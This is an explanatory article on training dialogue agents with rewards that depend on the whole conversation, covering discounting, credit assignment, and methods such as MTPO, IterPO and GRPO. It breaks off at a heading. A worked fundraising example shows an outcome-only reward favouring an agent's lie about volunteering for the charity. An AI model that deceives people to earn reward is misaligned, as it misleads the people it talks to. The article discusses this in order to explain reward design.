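# Rewarding dialogue agents for the whole conversation

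## What does it mean for a reward to depend on the whole conversation?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scorer grades the result with a number, and the training procedure makes actions with good grades more likely. For a dialogue agent built on a language model, the actions are the things it says. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that most of the common tools for training language models this way grade one reply at a time. A person writes something, the model answers, and the scorer grades the answer.

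A fundraiser may open with a few friendly remarks that bring in no money and ask for a donation later. Jiang and colleagues study agents meant to resolve a support issue or help a customer reach a decision. They point out that an early reply in such a conversation matters only through its effect on later ones, and that success is often clear only once the conversation is over. Anyone training a model for such conversations has to decide what to score and how a score given at the end should change what the model says at the start.

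### Policy, turn, state and return

Researchers call the model under training a policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next utterances, given the conversation so far. The same policy can therefore continue the same conversation in different ways. A turn is one utterance by the agent together with the reply it receives. The state is the information the policy can use when it chooses its next utterance. Jiang and colleagues define it as every message so far from the agent and the other party, in order.

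A reward is the number the scorer assigns to a turn. It may depend on the conversation so far, what the agent says next and the reply. In many applications, nearly all rewards are zero. When the goal is a sale, for instance, the only nonzero reward comes with the message in which the customer buys.

The policy's training target is the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given turn to the end, with later rewards weighted down:

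Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for turn t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one turn later counts for 90 percent of its original value, and one two turns later for 81 percent. Nobody knows in advance how the other party will reply, so training aims for a high average return. A value function estimates the expected return from a given point in the conversation onward.

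### Asking now or asking later

Take an agent that collects donations. It earns a reward of 1 if the person gives and 0 otherwise. If the agent asks at once, the person gives with probability 0.30. If the agent first makes one turn of small talk, the probability rises to 0.50. (The numbers are invented.)

Suppose the trainer scores each utterance on its immediate result. Small talk scores 0 and asking for a donation scores 0.30, so the model learns to ask at once every time. Now suppose the trainer scores each utterance on its return, which also counts later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn. Asking at once still scores 0.30, but small talk now scores 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, because it leads to a 0.50 chance of a donation one turn later. The model therefore learns to open with small talk, even though the reward has no term for friendliness.

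It does not keep winning for ever. If further small talk leaves the chance of a donation at 0.50, each extra turn only delays the reward:

| Turns of small talk before asking | Chance of a donation | Return from the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.295 |

After five turns of small talk, the agent would have done better to ask straight away. Whether small talk is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, γ. Below γ = 0.6, even one turn is not worth the wait. At γ = 1, waiting carries no penalty, so an agent that chats for fifty turns before it asks gets the same 0.50 as one that chats for a single turn, as long as the person stays on the line. The choice of γ may hardly matter in short dialogues. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement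 Learning*, trained NJFun, a telephone service that helped callers find things to do in New Jersey, and found that reasonable values of γ all led to the same learned policy. They used no discounting. However, their callers spoke at most a dozen times before the system looked up an answer, and the system wasn't using small talk to prepare them for a request.

For the model to learn to open with small talk, the reward for a donation also has to be applied to the opening utterance. Suppose an untrained model opens with small talk in half of its conversations and asks for the donation at once in the other half, for an average return of 0.375. Trainers usually subtract an expected return like this one, called the baseline, from the actual return, so that training reinforces only what did better than expected. Conversations that open with small talk average 0.075 above the baseline and those that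 open with the request average 0.075 below it, so the model gradually comes to open with small talk more often. If the trainer applies the result only to the utterance that contains the request, the model may learn to word its request better, but its openings will not change, however many donations they bring in.

So an ordinary reward for the outcome already favours early rapport if rapport raises the chance of success and the credit for success reaches the early turns. Even then, the benefit of rapport is not easy to learn. Half of the conversations with small talk still fail and three in ten of the blunt ones succeed, so the difference shows up only across many conversations.

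### What the scorer reads, when it pays, and what the update changes

Descriptions of these systems often conflate three decisions: which text the scorer reads, when it gives the reward, and which utterances the training update changes. Each can vary while the others stay fixed.

In the donation example, the scorer can determine the reward from the person's last message alone if it reads "yes, I'll give". A score computed only from the last reply is called a final-turn reward. It differs slightly from an outcome reward, which grades what the conversation achieved. If a person promises money in the last message but never pays, a scorer that checks the message will disagree with one that checks the charity's account. The agent can learn small talk from either reward, provided that the training update includes its opening messages. If the trainer updates only the final utterance, the agent may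 learn nothing about openings, even when a judge model (a language model that scores conversations) reads the whole transcript. Even if we know that the judge reads the whole conversation, we therefore know rather little about what the agent can learn from its score.

The timing of the reward is a separate matter. A scorer can score the conversation after each turn, once at the end, or at some frequency in between. Scores given after each turn are called process rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies the effect of this frequency, including whether two scores per episode (one complete run of the task, here a conversation) help much more than one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), the learner receives a single score at the end, which is the sum of ordinary rewards for the individual steps. The learning method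 uses many such totals to estimate what each step was worth. A score given at the end therefore need not reflect a subtle judgment of the conversation as a whole.

The crudest way to update the model is to give every utterance the same credit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how language models get credit for their actions, Zhang (2026) notes that widely used methods such as GRPO do this. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It then makes everything the model wrote in a better-than-average attempt more likely, including its mistakes. Other methods try to credit each turn according to its contribution.

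A recent system for agents that operate a computer shows how far reading and updating can come apart. In *SeekJudge* (2026), the reward server grades every single step of an attempt as well as the attempt as a whole. The training procedure then averages the step grades, combines that average with the overall grade into one number, and compares the number with those of seven other attempts at the same goal. Every step in the attempt receives the same resulting signal. The detailed grades exist, but a brilliant step and a useless one in the same attempt get equal credit. (Averaging the step grades, where one might have summed them, has a purpose too: a longer attempt earns nothing extra for its length. A dialogue agent with a small bonus for each pleasant turn would have an obvious reason to keep talking.)

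### Paying for the route

An outcome reward depends only on how the conversation ends. When the outcome is a donation, the reward favours small talk only because small talk happens to lead to more donations. A path-dependent reward can differ between two conversations with the same ending because they reached it differently.

Two conversations can both end with the agent asking "Would five dollars be all right?" and the person answering "Yes, that's fine." In one, the agent said in turn 2 that it volunteers for the charity at weekends, which is false because it is a language model. In the other, it said in turn 2 that the charity publishes its accounts, which is true. A final-turn reward gives both conversations the same score because the last words match, and an outcome reward does too because the charity gets five dollars either way. Only a reward that also depends on the earlier turns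 can score them differently.

The difference matters if the lie works. Suppose it raises the chance of a donation from 0.50 to 0.60, and ignore discounting. Training on the outcome alone then favours lying by 0.10. If the scorer also deducts 0.40 from any conversation that contains a lie, the expected reward is 0.20 for lying and 0.50 for honesty. Any deduction above 0.10 would be enough to favour honesty. The scorer could apply the deduction in turn 2, as a process reward, or at the end of the conversation. With discounting, a deduction at the end counts for less at turn 2 than an immediate one. A path-dependent reward can also include a bonus, such as one for rapport itself.

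In the work of Efroni and colleagues, two episodes that end alike can have different totals, but each step has a fixed reward that does not depend on the steps around it. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, drop that assumption. Their learner receives one label, good or bad, for the whole episode, and no hidden rewards for single steps need to exist. The chance of a "good" label follows the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve, where z is a score for the whole episode. Even if z is a plain sum over the steps, how much one step changes that chance depends on the other steps. Raising z from 0 to 1 lifts the chance from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 0.95 to 0.98. The same helpful remark therefore raises the chance much more in a middling conversation than in one that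 is already going well, so the best thing to say next may depend on how the conversation has gone. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) lets people sort whole episodes into several grades instead of two, on the argument that grades are easier to give and carry more information.

Scores for whole dialogues are much older than language models. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed in *PARADISE* to score a spoken dialogue as its task success minus penalties, such as for the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. Users rate their satisfaction in a survey, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings. In one example, two train-timetable agents find the same evening train from Turin to Milan, one in 23 utterances with ten spent on repairs, the other in 10 utterances with hardly any.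 Their task success is identical, but their scores differ because of the extra utterances and repairs. Around the year 2000, other work turned such scores into training signals. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), from Bell Labs, treated the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem over a sequence of decisions. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011) reports experiments from the late 1990s, despite the date on its online copy. It used a PARADISE score as the reward for the final state of each call to ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. All other rewards were zero, and the learning algorithm passed the final score back to the choices that had led there.

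The ELVIS experiment shows how much depends on whether a reward measures only the outcome of a conversation or also how the conversation gets there. Walker collected 219 dialogues from 73 callers. In the fitted score, the quality of speech recognition over the call had a weight of 0.54, twice the weight of 0.27 for whether callers thought they had completed the task. The learned policy took the lead in the conversation and asked for one item at a time. Six new callers then tried it in 18 dialogues, and their satisfaction averaged 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, against 27.5 for the callers who had used the randomly varying training version. The test was small and the baseline weak. Walker argues that the algorithm would have found no difference between the strategies if task completion had been the reward, because callers could finish their tasks with any of them. This slightly overstates the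 case, since reported completion in training was 0.87 when the system led and 0.80 when the caller did. But an outcome reward cannot distinguish between choices that lead to the same outcome, even when people care a good deal about those choices.

### The whole history as the state

In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the current state must contain all the information that determines a reward. A reward that depends on the lie in turn 2 seems to break this rule, since the lie is long past by the last turn.

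*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether it is good to hand over a pill now depends on what happened earlier. The paper describes an old remedy, which is to enlarge the state until it holds as much history as the reward needs. Sometimes one extra bit is enough. To reward only the first time the robot reaches a goal, the state needs a bit that records whether it has reached the goal before. The lie also needs one bit, which switches on in turn 2 and stays on, so that at the end the scorer can look at the last words and the bit and deduct accordingly. The paper sets out the conditions under which the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original one, so that the best policy for one gives the best policy for the other.

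If the state is the full transcript, as in the formulation of Jiang and colleagues, nobody has to work out which bits to add. Any score that one can compute from the transcript is a function of the final state, and the reward becomes formally ordinary. (Strictly, the transcript has to settle the question. Whether "the charity publishes its accounts" is true depends on the charity, and a scorer may need to check facts that the conversation does not contain.)

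Using the full transcript as the state creates a very large number of states. With only ten possible utterances and ten possible replies per turn, five turns allow ten billion different transcripts. Real language allows vastly more, so a learner will almost never see the same state twice. It can apply what it learned from one conversation to another only to the extent that it can recognise the two as similar. Singh and colleagues called the full transcript an "obvious but impractical" choice of state for NJFun. They had 311 training dialogues and reduced the conversation to seven features with 62 reachable states. A single bit summarised the earlier history by recording whether the system had had trouble understanding the caller. Even so, exact task completion rose from 52 percent under the random training policy to 64 percent under the learned one, just short of conventional statistical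 significance (p = 0.059), while callers' ratings did not change significantly.

This kind of compression can also remove the information the reward depends on. Walker points out that if two actions lead to the same state, and the only reward comes at the end, the algorithm assigns them equal value. If the donation agent's state recorded only that one turn had passed, opening with small talk would get the same credit as opening with the weather forecast for another city. Likewise, a learner with NJFun's 62 states could not have connected a penalty at the end to a lie in turn 2, because no feature would have recorded the lie.

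Chatterji and colleagues give an upper bound on their algorithm's regret, which is its total shortfall in successes compared with the best possible policy. Regret grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes (up to logarithmic factors), so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. But the bound has additional factors that grow with the length of the episode and the number of states. They attribute these factors to rewards that depend on history and arrive only at the end. Because this is an upper bound for one algorithm, a better method might have lower regret. The bound also assumes a finite set of states, and if the states were transcripts, there would be so many that the guarantee would be useless in practice.

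Language models reduce the problem because they take the transcript as input and can treat two differently worded openings as similar, which a table of 62 states cannot do. But they cannot use information that is missing from the transcript. Zhang stresses that a text history may leave out facts that affect the outcome, and proves that in the worst case, records of text, actions and results do not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. In a fundraising version of Zhang's construction, a human fundraiser hears the other person's tone of voice, chats only with the cheerful people, asks the others at once, and everybody gives. Chatting may have raised donations, because the cheerful people would have refused a blunt request, or it may lower them, because the others would have hung up on small talk. The written records fit both explanations equally well. An agent that learns from other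 people's logged conversations faces this problem. An agent that sees only the text and picks its openings partly at random avoids it, because its choices cannot depend on a mood it cannot observe.

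## Can a score for the whole conversation teach an early strategy by itself?

Trying different openings can teach an agent that small talk helps, but only if its training credits early remarks for late results. The most common way of training chat models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't do this. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry rule. It sets the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores, so raters should prefer a reply that scores one point higher about 73 percent of the time. The chat model then learns to write replies with high scores.

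A rater who compares two replies has to guess where each will lead. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that knows too little to answer a question well and can either answer anyway or ask the user for details. People usually want a direct answer, and whether asking for details was worthwhile depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it, neither of which the rater sees. A seller's very high opening price is hard to judge for the same reason. It looks like a mistake on its own, but it may be part of a good plan for raising the final price.

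Single-reply ratings can also cause the opposite error. If raters like friendly messages, the donation agent will learn to be friendly at every turn, whether or not this raises money. The ratings contain no information about when to stop chatting and ask for a donation.

### Comparing whole conversations

Lang and colleagues wait until the end of the conversation to make the comparison. The agent holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a judge decides which went better as a whole. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), looks for a policy whose conversations the judge would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In game theory, such a policy is a Nash equilibrium. This goal doesn't require a score for every conversation, which is useful because consistent scores may not exist. For example, a judge might prefer conversation A to B,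 B to C and C to A, and no set of three scores can match those preferences.

To connect the final verdict with an early reply, the algorithm estimates a quantity called Q for each possible reply. Q is the probability that the judge will prefer the finished conversation to a rival one, if the agent gives this reply now and follows its current policy afterwards. (The full definition also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour.) The rival conversation starts from the beginning, so a reply in turn 5 also competes with conversations that took a different route in turn 1. The update is then:

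new probability ∝ (original probability)^(αη) × (current probability)^(1 − αη) × e^(ηQ)

Here η sets the step size and α sets how strongly the policy is held to the original model. Suppose two openings are equally likely and have Q values of 0.6 and 0.4. With η = 1 and α = 0, one update raises the probability of the better opening from 50 to 55 percent, and further updates raise it more. Lang and colleagues prove that if the algorithm knows Q exactly, the policy approaches the equilibrium, and its distance from the equilibrium, by a standard measure, is at most a constant divided by the number of updates. With language models they have to estimate Q, so they train a second network to forecast the result after each turn.

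The test environment for the method, Education Dialogue, has one small language model play a teacher and another play a student. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on work, which the teacher does not know at the start. In one sample conversation, the teacher insists on lecturing until the anxious student ends the conversation. In another, the teacher agrees to a discussion and the student follows the material. An early question about how the student likes to learn could therefore improve the conversation many turns later.

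The main comparison was with ordinary single-turn training, in which a judge model chose between two replies and was instructed to consider their effect on the whole conversation. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, then compared the finished conversations. Multi-turn RLHF, which learns a score from comparisons of whole conversations, won 55 percent of these comparisons against single-turn RLHF when the teacher had 770 million parameters, and 82 percent when it had 3 billion. A variant of MTPO won 72 percent against the single-turn method at the smaller size and more than 90 percent at the larger.

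The advantage looks less consistent under a smaller judge model. That judge preferred multi-turn RLHF to single-turn RLHF in 60 percent of cases, but when it compared each with the model before reinforcement learning, the single-turn version won more often (84 percent against 79). The student and both judges were language models, and Lang and colleagues say their goal was agreement with Gemini Ultra. Their results support training on whole conversations when the grader will also judge whole conversations. Win rates do not show whether the teacher learned to ask about the student's preferences.

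In a second test, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at a high price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO nearly matched it at 57.1 with much less information, since it was trained only on which of two conversations had the better price.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

*CollabLLM* (2025) keeps the single reply as the thing to score and changes what the score measures. To score a reply, the method simulates how the conversation might continue after it and rates the resulting conversations against the user's overall goal. The reply's "multiturn-aware reward" is the expected rating:

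reward of a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + continuation)

R scores whole conversations, and the average is over the continuations that might follow. Fine-tuning then makes the agent more likely to choose replies whose possible continuations score higher on average. The paper relates this to estimating causal effects, since the score is meant to capture what would change if the agent said one thing instead of another.

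Scores based on simulated continuations are noisy. Suppose the donation agent simulates three continuations for each opening, and the chance of a donation is, as before, 0.30 if it asks at once and 0.50 if it starts with small talk. Small talk will collect more donations in only 54 percent of such comparisons. The two openings will tie in 28 percent, and asking at once will collect more in 17 percent. With thirty continuations each, small talk collects more about 93 percent of the time, but the trainer has to simulate sixty conversations to score two remarks. The scores also depend on the simulated partner. If it responds better to small talk than people do, the agent will learn to chat too much.

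Lang and colleagues included a similar method among their baselines. They took two candidate replies, continued the conversation from each to its end, and had the judge model compare the finished conversations. They then trained the teacher on these comparisons with single-turn RLHF. This teacher won only 48.5 percent of comparisons with one trained by a judge that had to predict how the conversations would go, although judging finished conversations would be expected to work better. Multi-turn RLHF beat it in 59 percent of comparisons.

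So looking ahead does not guarantee better training. Lang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the estimates go out of date. A continuation shows what happens if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, but training changes its behavior.

For example, suppose that after a turn of small talk, the untrained donation agent asks for a donation only half the time and otherwise says goodbye. Opening with small talk is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.225, less than the 0.30 from asking at once, so an accurate look-ahead would rate small talk below asking at once. Once the agent has learned always to ask after small talk, the same opening is worth 0.45, which makes it the better choice.

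### Repeated rounds of single-turn training

Jiang and colleagues update the estimates in every round. Their method, Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO), first deploys the current policy and logs complete conversations with their results. For every reply in the log, they compute the return from that point to the end. They train a reward model to predict this return from the conversation so far and the reply, so the model estimates Q in units of return. They then train the policy with ordinary single-turn GRPO, using the reward model to score several candidate replies at the same point in a conversation. Because the model predicts the return, they don't have to simulate the rest of the conversation. Deploying the new policy produces the next log.

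A classical result called the policy improvement theorem explains why improving one reply at a time improves the whole conversation. Suppose that at every point in a conversation, the new policy's replies have at least as high a Q on average as the old policy's. If the new policy chooses only the first reply and the old policy chooses the rest, the expected return is no lower than before. The return still does not fall if the new policy chooses the second reply too, and the same step can be repeated until it chooses every reply. The argument holds only if the values of Q are exact and there is an improvement at every point. Jiang and colleagues extend it to cover limited errors in both.

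In the example with the agent that often says goodbye, the agent would learn in the first round to ask for a donation after small talk, and could learn in the second that small talk is the better opening. But the first round also favours opening with the request. If the agent stops making small talk altogether, the second log will contain no examples of it, and the agent won't learn that it is the better opening. Jiang and colleagues discuss this danger and suggest, as one remedy, prompting the model to vary its tone, length and style at random during data collection. The trainer then has to correct for the difference between the logged behaviour and the policy being evaluated.

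They tested IterPO on six negotiation games between two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained only one of the copies. Each of four rounds produced 400 conversations, and the reward came at the end, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn. Two of the baselines help show the effect of the horizon, meaning how far into the future rewards count. ST-GRPO also trains one reply at a time but sets the discount factor to zero, so that only the immediate reward counts. MT-PPO trains on whole conversations with a learned value function. The table shows the average discounted return in new scenarios.

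| Game | Before training | ST-GRPO (no look-ahead) | MT-PPO (whole conversations) | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (price haggling) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing items) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview (five issues) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
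| Alliance (five issues) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

IterPO and ST-GRPO both update one reply at a time, so the difference between them comes from the horizon of the reward. IterPO did better in five games, but with only three training runs per method, the gains are clear only in Alliance and Deal or No Deal. Looking ahead hardly helped in Craigslist, where the parties haggle over a single price. MT-PPO updated over whole conversations and barely improved on the untrained model. In these games, then, the horizon mattered more than whether the update covered one reply or the whole conversation. MT-PPO may have done poorly partly because PPO normally learns from a steady supply of fresh conversations, and here it had only one fixed batch per round. Looking ahead failed for Lang and colleagues, which suggests that a long horizon helps only while the estimates match the current policy.

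Related algorithms estimate future returns differently. ArCHer learns separate value estimates for whole replies, and REFUEL learns from differences in return between pairs of continuations.

Jiang and colleagues also read the trained agents' conversations. In four of the games, the agents asked about the other party's priorities, proposed a complete deal earlier and spent fewer turns on small concessions. In Deal or No Deal and Job Interview, they revealed less about their own preferences, made more use of what the partner had told them, and traded concessions on issues they cared little about for gains on others. The reward had no term for any of these tactics, so a score at the end can teach an early strategy, at least against a simulated partner.

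Discounting encouraged the agents to learn an efficient strategy, because a quick deal keeps more of its value. The undiscounted reward also rose in all six games, so the deals themselves improved. These experiments show agents learning to gather information early, which is different from learning to build warmth or trust. Training worked only because the untrained model already closed some deals. If every conversation had ended without agreement, every return would have been zero and the agents would have had nothing to learn from.

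### Copying one score to every turn

IterPO makes a separate forecast for each reply. Many systems skip the forecast and credit the final result to everything the agent said. Jiang and colleagues tested a simple version called MT-KTO, which labels all of an agent's messages as good if the conversation ended in agreement and as bad if it did not. MT-KTO beat the untrained model in all six games and scored 0.54 in CaSiNo, the best result of any method.

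Copying the label works because mistakes occur a little more often in failed conversations than in successful ones. Suppose a clumsy remark lowers the chance of a donation from 0.50 to 0.40, and half of all conversations contain one. The average score is then 0.45. In four out of ten conversations with the remark, the person donates anyway, and training reinforces the remark with a weight of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. In the other six, training discourages it with a weight of 0.45. The average effect is 0.4 × 0.55 − 0.6 × 0.45 = −0.05, so the agent learns to avoid the remark, but this effect is small compared with the opposing weights that produce it.

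The smaller the effect of a single turn, the more conversations it takes to detect. Telling a 0.50 chance of success from a 0.30 chance takes about 90 conversations of each kind, assuming an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the same improvement of 0.20 comes from ten turns that contribute 0.02 each, detecting one turn's contribution takes about 9,800 conversations of each kind.

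Longer conversations also make each update noisier, because every turn contributes its own change to the same model weights. If each change has an independent random error with a variance of 0.25, the total variance rises from 2.5 for ten turns to 5 for twenty, while the signal about the opening stays the same size.

### What a group average adds to the noise

A better baseline can remove part of this noise. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives how much noise the baseline removes in two common training algorithms. PPO learns a value function and subtracts its forecast for the current point in the conversation. GRPO subtracts a baseline computed from a group of attempts at the same task, and this baseline is the same whether the current conversation is going well or badly.

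For each turn, training moves the model's weights by

U × (G − b)

where U is the direction that makes the agent's utterance more likely, G is the return from that turn on, and b is the baseline. Any baseline that does not depend on the utterance itself leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible utterances must add up to 1, so a push that favours all of them equally cancels out on average. PPO and GRPO therefore move the weights in the same direction on average (GRPO also rescales the update, which one can undo by changing the step size). They differ in how widely individual updates scatter around that average.

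Write V for the true expected return at this point in the conversation and c for the group baseline. Then

G − c = (G − V) + (V − c)

The first bracket is how far this conversation ends above or below its own forecast. The second is how far its forecast lies above or below the group baseline. Squaring both sides gives the two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to about zero, because conversations beat their forecast and fall short of it by equal amounts on average. This leaves

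noise with GRPO ≈ noise with PPO + average of |U|² × (V − c)²

The extra term is never negative, and it is zero only if every conversation has the same prospects at that turn. Let Δ be the sum of the extra terms over all turns and N the total noise with PPO. Then GRPO's signal-to-noise ratio is PPO's divided by 1 + Δ/N.

The derivation treats the noise at different turns as uncorrelated, which is roughly right if single utterances change the outcome only slightly. It also assumes that the length of U is unrelated to whether a conversation beats its forecast, that the group is large, and that PPO's value function is exact. Wang and colleagues analyse a version of GRPO that averages the rewards of all turns in the group and multiplies the result by the discounted number of turns still to come. If the only reward is a final score, copied to every turn without discounting, c is the group's average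 score and the same algebra applies.

Take a turn at which half of all conversations have become warm and half cold. Overall, half of the people donate, so c = 0.50. Let |U|² be 1 throughout. The extra noise then depends on how far apart the warm and cold conversations are:

| Chance of a donation (warm / cold) | Noise with PPO | Extra noise with GRPO | GRPO's signal-to-noise ratio relative to PPO's |
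|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

With chances of 0.80 and 0.20, GRPO needs about 1.6 times as many conversations as PPO for an equally reliable update. In the cold conversations, GRPO gives the average utterance 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, so even a remark that raises the chance of a donation to 0.30 gets −0.20. This penalty for being in a cold conversation cancels out over many conversations, but it adds noise that makes each update less reliable.

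The top row describes the opening. Before anyone has spoken, all conversations in the group have the same expected result, so the group average is already the right baseline, and using PPO's forecast as the baseline doesn't reduce noise at that turn. It does reduce noise at later turns, which helps the opening indirectly because all turns share the same weights. PPO can also use its forecast after the next turn in place of part of the final result. This reduces noise at the opening itself but introduces a systematic error if the forecast is wrong.

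Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the noise of both PPO and GRPO grows with the number of turns. The ratio between their noise levels can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how much prospects differ at a typical turn, so GRPO's disadvantage does not always get worse in longer conversations. A poor value function can reverse the ranking. In the third row, PPO loses its advantage if its forecasts are typically off by more than 0.30. In the researchers' own social dialogues, agents trained with PPO achieved their goals 9.9 percentage points more often than those trained with GRPO under the same reward.

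### Better recovery without better steps

Even when training on the final score succeeds, the agent may not have learned to make better choices at each step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents before and after such training. The tasks were coding, tool use, database queries, command-line work and a grid game, with no social dialogue. The agents were mostly Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the main training method was GRPO with one final score for each attempt.

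In the coding task, the agent submits a program, sees the test results and can revise it, for up to ten turns. During training, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the quality of single steps fell by 0.097. To measure step quality, Zhu and colleagues collected 512 situations from the untrained model's attempts, let the agent take the next step in each, and measured the share of tests its program passed. Part of the decline may be in situations that the trained agent now rarely encounters.

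A second comparison avoids this bias because half of the situations came from the trained agent's attempts and half from the untrained model's. In each situation both models proposed 16 next steps. The trained agent's steps were better on average in only 46.8 percent of the coding situations and 42.8 percent of the grid game situations.

After a mistake, the result was the opposite. Zhu and colleagues created error situations, which they call proxies for real errors, by making a bad move in the grid game or by having a small model damage the agent's program. In these situations, the trained agent chose the better step in 65.7 percent of cases in the grid game and 67.3 percent in the coding task. When both models continued from the same error, the trained agent solved 51.3 percent of the grid games and 38.5 percent of the coding problems, compared with 38.6 and 22.9 percent for the untrained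 model. The trained agent also did better on 191 errors that had actually occurred during tool use, correcting 41.4 percent of them in its next action, compared with 27.2 percent for the untrained model.

The trained agent's advantage also appeared only later in an attempt. In the early turns, its steps were no better than the untrained model's and sometimes worse.

These findings depend on what counts as a good step. In the coding task, submitting a program to find out which tests fail may be sensible and still score badly. The grid game has a better measure because the researchers could calculate each move's value over the rest of the game, but they assumed perfect play afterwards. For an agent that makes mistakes, a safe detour can be wiser than the shortest path, yet it would score worse on this measure. Scores on these measures could therefore decline even if the agent's steps suit the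 way it will actually continue.

Results under turn limits give more direct evidence of a practical weakness. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix, a modified training method.

| Task | Turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
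| Grid game | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Coding | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Coding | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool use | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Tool use | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Database queries | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary GRPO training improved performance on every task when the agent had all its turns. When it had only a quarter of them, training helped on no task and made performance on the coding task worse. The coding problems were still solvable under the shorter limit, since an agent can in principle write a correct program in its first turn. Agents based on two other models showed the same dependence on the number of turns.

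Zhu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The untrained model found the trained agent's individual actions almost as likely as its own, but it gave the complete sequences a far lower probability than the trained agent did. Small differences multiply. If each of twenty steps is only half as likely under the untrained model, the whole sequence is about a million times less likely. This fits with another of their results: even with up to 128 attempts at each task, the untrained model solved fewer tasks than the trained one. Training seems to have made the agent better at stringing plausible steps together. (Some of the gap in probability is unavoidable, because an agent's own attempts are on average more likely under its own policy than under any other.)

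Neither GRPO nor PPO did better on every task. With all turns available, PPO did better than GRPO in the grid game and tool use but worse in coding and database queries, at both model sizes. With few turns, PPO still outperformed the untrained model in the grid game, but no longer in coding. Accurate scores for each step also helped in the grid game, where one can compute them. For tool use, even GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong recent model, could not supply step scores that reliably solved the problem.

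If dialogue agents learn in the same way, training on the final score could make them better at winning back an annoyed person but no better at avoiding the annoyance in the first place. The experiments cannot show whether this happens. In the coding task, a failed test uses up one turn and the agent can submit a new program, whereas a person may hang up after a bad opening, or stay and trust the agent less. When people leave early, a bad opening lowers the final score more.

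BudgetMix creates a similar pressure. It keeps the final score as the reward but varies the turn limit during training, from a tenth of the maximum to all of it, and the agent knows the limit. An attempt that runs out of turns earns no reward, so the agent cannot always count on having time to repair a bad start. Averaged over tasks, algorithms and both model sizes, this raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the turns and by 4.0 points when they had three quarters, with little change at the full number. The quality of individual steps stayed level or rose slightly during training. Someone training dialogue agents could try the same method with simulated partners who lose patience after different numbers of turns.

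## How is the final result credited to the turns that earned it?

When training copies the final score to every turn, it takes a great many conversations to identify which remarks mattered. Someone who reads the finished transcript can often tell much sooner. If a donor ends with "I wasn't going to give, but then you told me about the accounts", the remark about the accounts deserves more credit than the greeting. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of hindsight attribution, in which a judge model divides the credit among the turns only after reading how the conversation ended.

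### A judge that knows the ending

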